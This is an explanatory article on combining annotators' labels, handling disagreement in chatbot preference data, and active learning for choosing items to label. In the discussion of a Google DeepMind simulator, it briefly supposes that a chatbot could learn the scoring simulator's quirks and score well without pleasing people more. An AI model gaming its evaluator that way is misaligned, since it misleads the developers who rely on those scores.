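A majority vote is easy to calculate, but it gives a careful annotator no more weight than a careless one. Suppose three annotators check whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. One, who is right 90% of the time, says yes. The other two, each right 60% of the time, say no, so the answer is labeled not harmful.

If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and the annotators make their mistakes independently, the three answers point the other way:

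- If the true label is yes, the chance of getting these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
- If it is no, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The probability of yes is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 0.8. This is a weighted vote in which an annotator with accuracy q has a weight of log(q/(1 - q)). Six annotators with 60% accuracy would be needed to outvote the one with 90%. Two annotators with 75% accuracy would exactly balance that person, so with three votes, weighting changes the result only when one annotator is much better than the others.

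Teams seldom know how accurate their annotators are. Many avoid the problem through adjudication, in which an expert settles the items that annotators disagree on. If two annotators are each 70% accurate and the expert is 95% accurate, the final labels are 88.9% accurate (the 49% of items that both annotators get right, plus 95% of the 42% on which they disagree). Even a perfect expert couldn't raise accuracy above 91%, because the two annotators agree on the wrong label for the other 9%. A majority vote among three such annotators, with no expert, reaches 78.4%.

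### Estimating who is reliable

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate annotators' error rates without knowing any true labels. Their problem came from medicine, where several doctors had taken histories from the same patients. The method alternates between two calculations:

1. Start with a guess about each item, such as the share of votes for each label.
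2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate how often each annotator gives each answer for each true label. Also calculate how common each label is.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the current guesses give four chatbot answers a 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 probability of being harmful, and an annotator flagged only the first. The expected number of harmful answers is 2 (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1), and the annotator's one flag accounts for 0.9 of them, so the estimate is that this person catches 45% of harmful answers. The same calculation for harmless answers gives 1.9 out of 2, or 95%. Step 3 then uses both rates:

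P(label k) ∝ how common k is × the product, over annotators, of P(the answer they gave, if k is true)

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with three annotators that works well for harmful content. Suppose 20% of items are harmful, and the annotators have these rates:

| Annotator | Correct on harmful items | Correct on harmless items | Answer |
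|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 60% | Harmful |
| 2 | 65% | 70% | Harmful |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | Harmless |

The vote produces the label "harmful", but the probability that the item is harmful is only 11%, partly because harmful items are rare. If half of all items were harmful, the same answers would give a probability of 34%.

Estimating separate error rates for each true label also makes biased annotators useful. Someone who flags every harmful item and half of the harmless ones is right only 60% of the time in this dataset, but their "harmless" labels are always correct. Someone who flags 90% of items regardless of content has no effect on the result, because each of their answers is equally likely whether the item is harmful or harmless. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that a person who always answers a yes/no question wrongly is as informative as one who is always right, although the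 method fails if too many annotators do this.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid-Skene with majority voting in a simulation with three, five or seven votes per item. When some annotators were adversarial, Dawid-Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels. Without them, the advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. A simpler scheme, which weighted annotators by how often they matched the consensus, gave the same results as majority voting with three votes per item, probably because each person's own vote made up a third of the consensus. The simulated annotators made their mistakes independently, as Dawid-Skene assumes, so real gains may be smaller.

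A team can also combine the method with expert judgment. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test of how well models recognise sights and sounds in videos, kept the labels of a trusted set of items fixed and used them to set each annotator's starting error rates. It also credited each in-house expert with 50 correct answers for each possible label before the first round. The experts therefore had a strong influence from the start, but the other annotators' answers could still outweigh theirs.

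### MACE

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) makes the simpler assumption that, on each item, an annotator either gives the correct label or answers without regard to the content. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) estimates how often each annotator disregards the content, and which labels they choose when they do.

Suppose an annotator tries 80% of the time and otherwise clicks "harmful" nine times out of ten. That person calls a harmless item harmful 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9), but calls a harmful item harmless only 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1). MACE therefore treats "harmless" from this annotator as much stronger evidence than "harmful".

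Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three existing sets of crowdsourced labels for which experts had supplied the right answers. The table shows how closely different measures of an annotator's reliability correlated with the share of items the annotator got right.

| Task | Raw agreement with others | Cohen's kappa | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
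| Which of two events came first? | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Which meaning does a word have here? | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

Kappa did badly on the third task because almost everyone correctly chose the same few labels. MACE's figures come from a version that assumes most annotators either usually try or usually don't. Without that assumption, MACE's correlation on the third task was only 0.44.

MACE improved the labels less than it improved the ranking of annotators. Compared with a majority vote, it raised accuracy from 90% to 93% on the first task and from 93% to 94% on the second, and left it at 99% on the third. Accuracy rose further, to 98% on the first two tasks, when MACE labelled only the 75% of items whose labels were most certain. Leaving out uncertain items suits a team that is building a training set and can discard some, but it would remove the hard cases from a test set.

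These methods are still the standard baselines. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (November 2026) compares its approach with majority voting, Dawid-Skene, MACE and GLAD, which also estimates each item's difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the probability of a correct answer in GLAD as 1/(1 + exp(-ability × easiness)), so even a skilled annotator does little better than chance on a very hard yes/no item.

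### When the estimates go wrong

Estimating an annotator's error rates accurately takes many answers from that annotator. If an annotator gets 80 of 100 items right, their true accuracy is probably between 71% and 87%. If they get eight of ten right, it could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. These ranges assume the right answers are known, but in practice the method has to estimate those too. Dawid-Skene needs more data as the number of possible labels grows. With five possible labels, it estimates 20 separate rates for each annotator, while MACE estimates five. Both methods work by comparing annotators' answers, so neither can be used if every item has only one label.

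Both methods also assume that annotators make mistakes independently. If three people with 70% accuracy agree, the calculation gives their label a 93% chance of being right. But if two of them copied the third, the chance is only 70%. An unclear instruction can have much the same effect. When four annotators misread a definition in the same way and a fifth reads it correctly, the method treats the shared misreading as correct and marks the fifth annotator as unreliable. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, which raised their agreement even though they were wrong.

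People who hold a minority view can look like poor annotators for the same reason. Kohli applied Dawid-Skene to the DICES ratings of chatbot safety, in which people often disagree. In the smaller of the two DICES datasets, the method gave one label a probability above 99% for 98% of the conversations. Across both datasets, it estimated that annotators recognised unsafe conversations 78% to 83% of the time but safe ones only 50% to 61%, so it attributed many dissenting answers to poor annotation. Kohli judged the method against the original split of answers, so the experiment shows that the method discards the split but doesn't show that the split was right.

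The damage is greater when a team uses reliability scores to remove annotators. Hovy and colleagues note that removing the annotator who disagrees most always raises agreement, and that repeating this would eventually leave only one annotator. MACE only reduces such an annotator's influence, but other projects have used its scores to exclude people. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that filtering out supposed spammers distorts the distribution of labels.

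*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method meant to separate real disagreement from careless answers by allowing the correct label to differ between groups of annotators. In simulations, the method recovered most of the correct labels for both a majority group and a minority group that had a quarter as much data. Accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as the rate of spam rose from zero to 25%. It is hard to tell a different view from a careless answer when few minority annotators label an item. The method also can't find a group that the team hasn't recorded.

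### Keeping the split

A team that expects people to disagree can train on soft labels instead of choosing a winner. If 100 annotators divide 62 to 25 to 13 over three answers, the soft label is 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13. The training loss is:

loss = -(0.62 × log p1 + 0.25 × log p2 + 0.13 × log p3)

Here p1, p2 and p3 are the model's probabilities for the three answers. The loss is lowest when they match the share of annotators who chose each answer, whereas training on the majority label pushes p1 towards 1.

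Label smoothing, an alternative that requires no extra annotation, takes a little probability from the winning label and spreads it evenly over all the options. Kohli compared it with soft labels on sentence pairs that each had 100 answers. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels, 0.49 with majority labels, and between 0.45 and 0.49 with five different amounts of smoothing. Smoothing makes a model less confident about everything, so it doesn't help the model learn which items divide people. On the third of items with the most disagreement, heavy smoothing matched the split in annotators' answers slightly better than soft labels did, but on the clearest third, its error was more than twice that of soft labels.

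A soft label still combines everyone's answers into one distribution. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) proposes predicting each annotator's answer separately and aggregating the predictions at the end, so the team can change how it combines them without retraining the model. Predicting a person's answers works only if that person has labelled enough items. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) found that one such model did poorly for annotators with few labels, and that its own method narrowed the gap.

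Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, made the choice of people explicit. Whoever deploys the model decides who sits on the jury, the model predicts each juror's answer, and the combined answer becomes the output. Suppose 80% of the people a comment targets would call it toxic, but only 30% of everyone else would. If the targeted group fills a tenth of the seats, the expected share of votes for "toxic" is 35%. If it fills half of them, the share is 55% and the verdict will usually flip. An ordinary majority vote also depends on who the annotators are, but nobody has to record who they are or why they were chosen.

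Researchers now compare such methods in a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements. The first, in 2021, had only one subjective task, humour. The second, in 2023, had only subjective tasks, such as detecting misogyny and hate speech. For the third, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues asked teams to predict both the distribution of answers to each item and individual annotators' answers (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). Fifteen teams took part, using datasets on irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another.

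The three best systems first predicted individuals' answers, then derived the distributions from those predictions. Examples of a person's earlier answers helped the winning system a great deal, while age, gender and other demographics made almost no difference. Another team, however, found nationality and ethnicity useful. Individuals' answers were hardest to predict in the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators. The winning system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline.

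The winner's predictions of the share of people who would find a reply ironic were off by about 21 percentage points on average, and the simple baseline's by 26. Much of that error may be unavoidable because the irony items had only about five annotators each. If 30% of all people find a reply ironic, the share in a random group of five will differ from 30% by 17 points on average. The competition also tested systems only on annotators whose earlier answers they had seen, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict a new person's answers.

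### How often preferences split

Annotators often disagree about the preference pairs used to train chatbots. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets of mostly real user requests: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

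The researchers then read samples of these pairs to work out what had divided people. A pair could have several causes.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in what people want rather than from careless work. Their evidence is suggestive, but they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. Two responses might differ in length, for example, even though annotators disagreed about them for another reason. When three of the researchers checked how consistently they could assign causes, their agreement was moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2).

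Ideally, a reward model would give only a small gap in scores to a pair of responses that divides people, but Zhang and colleagues found that the gaps for these pairs were similar to those for pairs on which people agreed. Training on a majority label removes the disagreement from the training data, but training on every individual answer didn't solve the problem either. It made the models less confident in general, but not noticeably less confident about the pairs that divided people.

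One measure of this is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more contested than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement. Guessing gives 0.5, and Bradley-Terry models got between 0.44 and 0.49, so a small gap between the scores they gave two responses did not indicate that annotators disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a mean and a spread. It treats a difference of less than 0.5 between two answers' scores as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. If the average difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call the pair a tie and almost none will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call it a tie and 45% will have a strong preference, split evenly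 between the two answers. A model that gives each answer a single score can't distinguish these cases.

This model identified contested pairs better, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted which answer people preferred as well as a standard reward model did. Another version, which predicted the distribution of ratings, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Such a model can help a team find contested pairs, but it will miss many of them, since these scores are well below the maximum of 1.

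Contested pairs can also distort tests. Zhang and colleagues used their method to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. On 21 of these, some chatbots complied with the request and others refused. The judge always preferred the answer that complied, so a company that chose a more cautious policy would lose points on all 21.

### Whose answers HelpSteer3 drops

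Many datasets remove this kind of disagreement before anyone trains on them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of 40,476 preference pairs from more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale from -3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no tie option. They could also say that neither answer was valid.

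The researchers discarded a pair if anyone chose "neither". For the rest, they kept only the three answers closest to one another. If these three still differed by more than 2, they excluded the pair. Otherwise, they averaged the three and rounded the result. They published the pairs that rounded to zero but didn't use them to train their reward models.

Suppose five annotators score a pair of answers -3, -2, -2, 1 and 2. The three scores closest to each other, -3, -2 and -2, average -2.3. The pair enters the dataset as a clear win for the first answer, although two of the five annotators preferred the second.

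If the limit on disagreement refers to the gap between the highest and lowest of the three answers, it has no effect when there are five annotators. At least three of the five must favour the same side, and three answers on the same side can't be more than 2 apart. The rule therefore keeps the pair even when the annotators split three to two and all feel strongly. With three annotators, one strong objection is enough to exclude the pair. Collecting more opinions on a contested pair can make it more likely to enter the dataset as if the annotators had agreed.

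Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which they attribute partly to this filtering. It covers only the answers left after filtering, so it doesn't show how much the annotators originally agreed. Filtered preferences in the earlier HelpSteer2 data had a kappa of 0.88, while Zhang and colleagues calculated 0.39 from unfiltered ratings. These two figures come from different question formats, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

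The best reward model trained on the filtered data scored 82.4% on one benchmark and 73.7% on another, about ten points above earlier results. But HelpSteer3 also had specialist annotators and harder, more varied tasks, so these scores don't show how much the filtering contributed. Three of the dataset's creators also worked on *Diverging Preferences*, which had a different aim. Dropping outliers can help a model pick the generally preferred answer, but it leaves the model no examples from which to learn when people disagree.

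### Why a reward model may not follow the majority

Even if a team keeps every annotator's answer, fitting one reward model to all the answers still aggregates them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a standard Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their average win rate against all the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count.

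Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Most people prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, but B has the highest average win rate, so it gets the highest score. Training adjusts each answer's score until its average predicted win rate matches its actual one. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores end up in the same order as the actual averages. The three scores can't reproduce all three proportions at once. B ends up about 0.3 above A, and the model predicts that only 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do.

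If annotators had compared only A and B, A would have won. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, reverses the order of A and B, so the result depends on which answers the developers include. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is equally likely to come up, and that the model can give each answer any score. Real projects compare a few answers per prompt, so the theorem describes a tendency rather than an exact ranking.

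B isn't necessarily a bad choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people put A last. The Borda count is more troubling when a few people have much more at stake than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from wealthier families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose including the information gives 10 points of benefit to the 20% who need it and takes 1 point from everyone else. The average benefit is 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 - 0.8 × 1), but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a choice doesn't show how much it matters to the person making it.

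The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, if more than a third of the people who prefer A falsely rank B last, B's average falls below 0.6 and A wins.

Pooling labels can cause problems even when nobody disagrees about values, if annotators have answered different questions. In HH-RLHF, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the combined model.

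Like Zhang and colleagues, they addressed this by predicting a distribution of scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the low end of that distribution penalises any answer that some annotators would score badly. One version of the method reduced the share of harmful choices to 13.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard combined model. When a team knows which question each annotator answered, it can also train a separate model for each question and decide openly how to weigh the models.

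### Noise or information

The case for removing disagreement is strongest when an item has a right answer that annotators can check. Examples include whether a program runs, what a contract states, which animal is in a clear photograph, and whether an answer breaks a company's clear, written policy. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) says that if nearly everyone agrees on such an item, the rest were probably not paying attention. For these items, Dawid-Skene or adjudication should give better labels than a simple vote, and a soft label would teach the model to reproduce people's mistakes.

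*When the Majority is Wrong* argues that a majority vote can mislabel hate speech. People in the group that a statement targets often judge it differently from most annotators, and they may understand it better. A majority vote discards their view when they are outnumbered, and weighting annotators by how often they agree with the consensus reduces their influence further. The same argument applies, with less at stake, to judgments of tone, humour and the right length for an answer. For these tasks, a soft label or a model of individual annotators keeps information that a single label would lose.

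But a split doesn't prove that people hold different values. Ghafouri and colleagues found that some annotators contradict themselves on near-identical items. They argue that a team should check whether answers reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. If annotators understand "helpful" differently, for example, the team should rewrite the question instead of building a model for each reading. This is a fair objection to keeping all disagreement, but it doesn't justify treating the majority as correct.

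Preference pairs are difficult because the same pair can contain both kinds of disagreement. One annotator may choose the shorter answer because they like brevity, and another because they missed a factual error. The VariErr dataset, described by Leonardelli and colleagues, shows how a team might tell these apart. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. They then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense. A label is probably a mistake if nobody defends it in the second round, and probably a legitimate reading if annotators who chose differently accept it. The second round took 7,732 judgments, so most teams could do it only for a sample.

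Whichever method a team chooses, it should store each annotator's answers separately so that it can recalculate the labels if it later changes its mind about what the disagreement means.

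## Letting a model choose what people label next

Aggregation works with whatever items annotators have labelled. In active learning, a model helps to decide which items those are. Suppose a team has 100,000 chatbot answers and can afford to label 3,000 of them as harmful or harmless. If it picks them at random, many will be easy cases that a partly trained model already gets right, and labels on those teach the model little. Active learning tries to spend the budget on the other cases, in a loop:

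1. Annotators label a small first batch.
2. A model trains on the labels.
3. The model predicts a label for each remaining item, and the software uses the predictions to score how much a human label would help.
4. The software moves the highest-scoring items to the front of the queue, annotators label some of them, and the loop returns to step 2.

A team that intends to label all 100,000 answers gains nothing from this, because the loop only changes the order.

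### Running the loop on a platform

*Write your own ML backend* explains that a model used with Label Studio runs on its own server, and a developer writes the functions that connect it to the platform. The `predict` function returns predictions for the items it receives, and `fit` trains the model. When an annotator submits an answer, Label Studio sends a message to the server, which runs `fit`. When the annotator moves on, Label Studio calls `predict` to get the latest prediction for the next item.

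This setup is easy to get wrong. By default, the message sent when someone submits an answer doesn't include the answer, so `fit` has to request it separately. HumanSignal's *Set up active learning with Label Studio* explains that Label Studio shows the items with the lowest prediction scores first, on the assumption that a low score means low confidence. But the score comes from the developer's code, and if that code returns the probability that an answer is harmful, the queue will start with the answers the model is most confident are harmless.

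Only the paid version of Label Studio reorders the queue automatically. Users of the free version can fetch predictions, sort the items by score, label for a while, and then stop to retrain the model.

By default, Potato first trains its model when 10 items have labels, then retrains it after every five annotations and reorders up to 100 items, according to Potato's *Active Learning Administrator Guide*. Training runs in the background, so annotators continue in the old order until it finishes. The model is usually a simple classifier that works from word counts, to keep each training round short.

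Waiting for a model to retrain may matter less than designers assume. In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing and collected details of 33 recent active-learning projects with human annotators. Waits between rounds ranged from under a minute to a week, and more than half of those who answered the question about waiting would accept a day. That is long enough to retrain a much better model than one based on word counts.

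Longer waits mean larger batches, which can be repetitive. If a model can't recognise sarcasm, the 100 items it is least sure of may all be sarcastic, and the last 50 will teach it less than the first 50. Potato's *Active Learning Query Strategies* therefore offers a diversity setting, which picks the items least similar to those already labelled, and a hybrid setting, which by default weights uncertainty at 70% and diversity at 30%.

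The loop also has a cold-start problem, since a model with no labels can't rank anything. If 10% of answers are harmful, a random first batch of 10 contains no harmful ones 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10), and a classifier can't learn a category without examples. With 50 items, the risk is 0.5%. Potato's guide recommends waiting for 20 to 50 labeled items. Potato can also use a large language model to choose the first items, mixing random ones with those on which the model's confidence is between 0.4 and 0.7.

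### Measuring uncertainty

The most common way to score items is uncertainty sampling, which picks those on which the model's prediction is least certain. For a yes/no question, the standard measure is entropy:

H(p) = -p × log2(p) - (1 - p) × log2(1 - p)

Here p is the predicted probability of "yes", and the result is in bits. A prediction of 0.5 has the maximum entropy, 1 bit. A prediction of 0.55 has an entropy of 0.99 bits, and a prediction of 0.95 has 0.29, so people label the item at 0.55 first. Potato's default score, one minus the probability of the most likely answer, gives the same order for yes/no questions.

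The same formula can rank long recordings. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes a detector that estimates, for each moment in a robot's attempt at a task, the probability that something has gone wrong. People find it easier to label a whole attempt than isolated moments, so the method averages the entropy over all the moments and sends the attempts with the highest averages to annotators. Averaging can hide a few uncertain moments in a long attempt. If five moments out of 500 are highly uncertain and the rest have almost no entropy, the average is about 0.01 bits, and the recording goes near the back of the queue.

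Entropy can't distinguish an item the model hasn't learned to judge from one with no clear answer. To see the difference, suppose a team trains two models on different parts of its labels and averages their predictions.

| Item | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Entropy of the average | Average of the two entropies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment X | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
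| Comment Y | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

Uncertainty sampling ranks the comments equally. But both models expect annotators to split evenly on X, so neither "yes" nor "no" would count against either model. On Y, the models contradict each other, and a label would be evidence about which one is right. The last column is the score that BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) uses:

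BALD = H(average prediction) - average of H(each prediction)

The 0.71 bits measure how much the label would reduce the team's uncertainty about which model to trust. If the team considers the two models equally credible and an annotator says "yes" to Y, the probability that Model 1 is the better one rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.29.

Potato's version trains five classifiers, each on a random 80% of the labelled data. This takes more computing than uncertainty sampling, and the classifiers can all make the same mistakes on a kind of item if the labelled data contain no examples of it.

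The calculation also assumes that the annotator's answer is correct. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) lists this among the unrealistic assumptions of traditional active learning, along with a single annotator and a constant cost per label. If the annotator is right 70% of the time, the probability of a "yes" about Y is 0.68 under Model 1 and 0.32 under Model 2, and the expected gain drops from 0.71 bits to about 0.10.

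Comment X is like the preference pairs and toxic comments on which people disagree. A model that has correctly learned that opinion is evenly divided will keep predicting 0.5, so uncertainty sampling will keep sending such items to annotators. If each item gets only one label, the team pays for labels that are effectively random. BALD avoids this when its models have learned the split, but a team that wants to study disagreement should seek these items out and collect many labels on each. Either way, annotators get harder items. Active-learning users in Romberg and colleagues' survey reported hard annotation cases more often than any other obstacle.

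### How much it saves

Most published savings come from simulations, in which researchers hide the labels of a finished dataset and reveal each item's label when the model selects that item. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) was an early warning. It tested three types of text classifier, all standard before large language models, on four datasets, including film reviews and customer reviews. One classifier chose the training items by entropy, and then either the same classifier or a different one was trained on them.

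When a classifier trained on the 20% of items it had chosen, its accuracy was on average 0.5 percentage points higher than with a random 20%, with results ranging from 1.8 points better to 1.7 points worse. When a different classifier trained on those chosen items, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than with random items, and it was lower in 14 of the 24 combinations. Items that are informative for one model can be redundant or misleading for another. In a task that involved finding names in text, however, the chosen items helped the other model too.

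Teams often keep using labelled data after replacing the model that chose which items to label. The model that chooses the items can also differ from the one being trained from the start, for example when a word-count classifier orders Potato's queue and the team then trains a language model on the results. The experiment is too old to show how large the loss would be today, but a team can check by training its final model once on a few hundred items from the queue and once on the same number of random items, then comparing the results.

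More recent results from image classification also suggest modest gains. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) found that active learning alone improved average accuracy by 1% to 4% over random selection, while pretraining on other images and training on altered copies of the labelled images improved it by up to 60%. When the researchers used the best combination of those techniques, some active-learning methods still gave a small additional gain, but methods based purely on diversity didn't reliably beat random selection. Active learning also took a lot of computation because the researchers had to retrain the classifier after every 500 labels, which meant 60 rounds to reach 30,000 labels.

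Practitioners are more positive. In Romberg and colleagues' survey, respondents rated active learning effective in 67% of the projects, and 28 of the 33 who described a project would use it again. Most used uncertainty sampling with small language models such as BERT, and only two used a model with more than a billion parameters. However, the researchers emailed the survey to 601 people who had published on active learning, and few respondents can know how well their projects would have done with randomly chosen items. The survey is therefore weak evidence that active learning caused the projects' success.

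### Choosing which answers to compare

Active learning can help more with preference data because the software can choose both the prompt and the answers people compare. If a model writes 16 answers to a question about sourdough, there are 120 possible pairs, and labeling many of them would barely improve a reward model.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report the largest savings. Their system at Google DeepMind generates 16 answers to each prompt and estimates every answer's score with 100 small networks attached to the reward model. For each pair of answers, the networks give 100 estimates of the probability that a person would prefer the first. The system selects the pair whose estimates vary most for labeling, following the same reasoning as BALD. For a prompt asking whether a sentence was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive."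 and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

The system updated both the reward model and the chatbot after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a standard method that used 200,000. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing better pairs, because the standard method collected all its data from the original chatbot and trained only afterwards. Frequent updates with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than the standard method. Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices would match a billion under the standard method, a thousandfold saving, but they extrapolate the standard method's curve from only 200,000 choices.

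The choices came from a simulator, a larger reward model that Google had trained on real human feedback. The simulator followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and was unaffected by fatigue, whereas human annotators would be less consistent. It also scored the final results, so a chatbot that learned its quirks would score well without pleasing people more. The tenfold saving is good evidence that the algorithm learns efficiently from consistent feedback, but how much of that saving would remain with human annotators is unknown.

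*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection rules. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models each wrote an answer, a rule chose two of the answers, and a large language model judged which was better. The researchers used the resulting pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to train a chatbot with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks with a maximum score of 1.

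| Rule for choosing the pair | Chatbot trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that are each likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One likely to be the best, one likely to be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest gap that the estimates allow | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large model's answer and a tiny model's, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

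For the chatbot, choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse than choosing at random, while selecting for a large gap in quality worked much better. With rules of this second kind, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

The method in the last row pairs a large model's answer with a tiny model's and assumes the large model's is better. It required no annotation and gave the highest chatbot score. This complicates the case for active learning, because much of the benefit for DPO seems to come from the contrast between the answers rather than from anyone's judgment of them. The method did badly for reward models and with two other training algorithms, probably because all the pairs came from the same two models.

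*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite rule, arguing that pairs with almost equal scores are the most ambiguous and so the most informative. The mathematics supports this for estimating scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one choice provides p(1 - p) units of information about the gap between two scores, where p is the probability that the annotator prefers the first answer. That is 0.25 when the scores are equal (p = 0.5) and 0.0475 when p is 0.95, so the closer pair provides about five times as much information.

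But a chatbot in training needs examples of what to do and what to avoid, and two equally good answers don't show either. Labels for near-ties also depend on annotators choosing consistently when they hardly have a preference. Pairs with a clear gap in quality look like the safer default for DPO with human feedback. Reward models also need variety, and random pairs worked fairly well for training them.

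Both experiments selected answers but not prompts. The overview in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) describes other methods that select prompts, for example by how uncertain the model is about its own answer and how far apart the candidate answers' rewards are. Asghari and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues both leave prompt selection to future work. A team that tries prompt selection should check which users' questions the queue leaves out, because a reward model can be confident and wrong about subjects that were rare in its training data.

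### Test items from the same queue

Active learning deliberately collects an unrepresentative sample, so a score calculated on items from the queue can be badly wrong. Suppose a pool contains 800 easy answers and 200 hard ones. A classifier mislabels 5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, for a total of 120 errors in 1,000, or 12%. The software decides separately for each answer whether to send it to an annotator, and it is more likely to send the hard ones.

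| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the pool | 800 | 200 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Answers labelled, on average | 80 | 100 |
| Errors found, on average | 4 | 40 |
| Weight of each answer | 10 | 2 |

The raw error rate is 44 out of 180, or 24%, twice the true figure. To correct it, the team weights each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection, so each labelled easy answer stands for 10 in the pool and each hard one for 2. The weighted errors add up to 120 (4 × 10 + 40 × 2) and the weighted answers to 1,000 (80 × 10 + 100 × 2), which gives an error rate of 12%.

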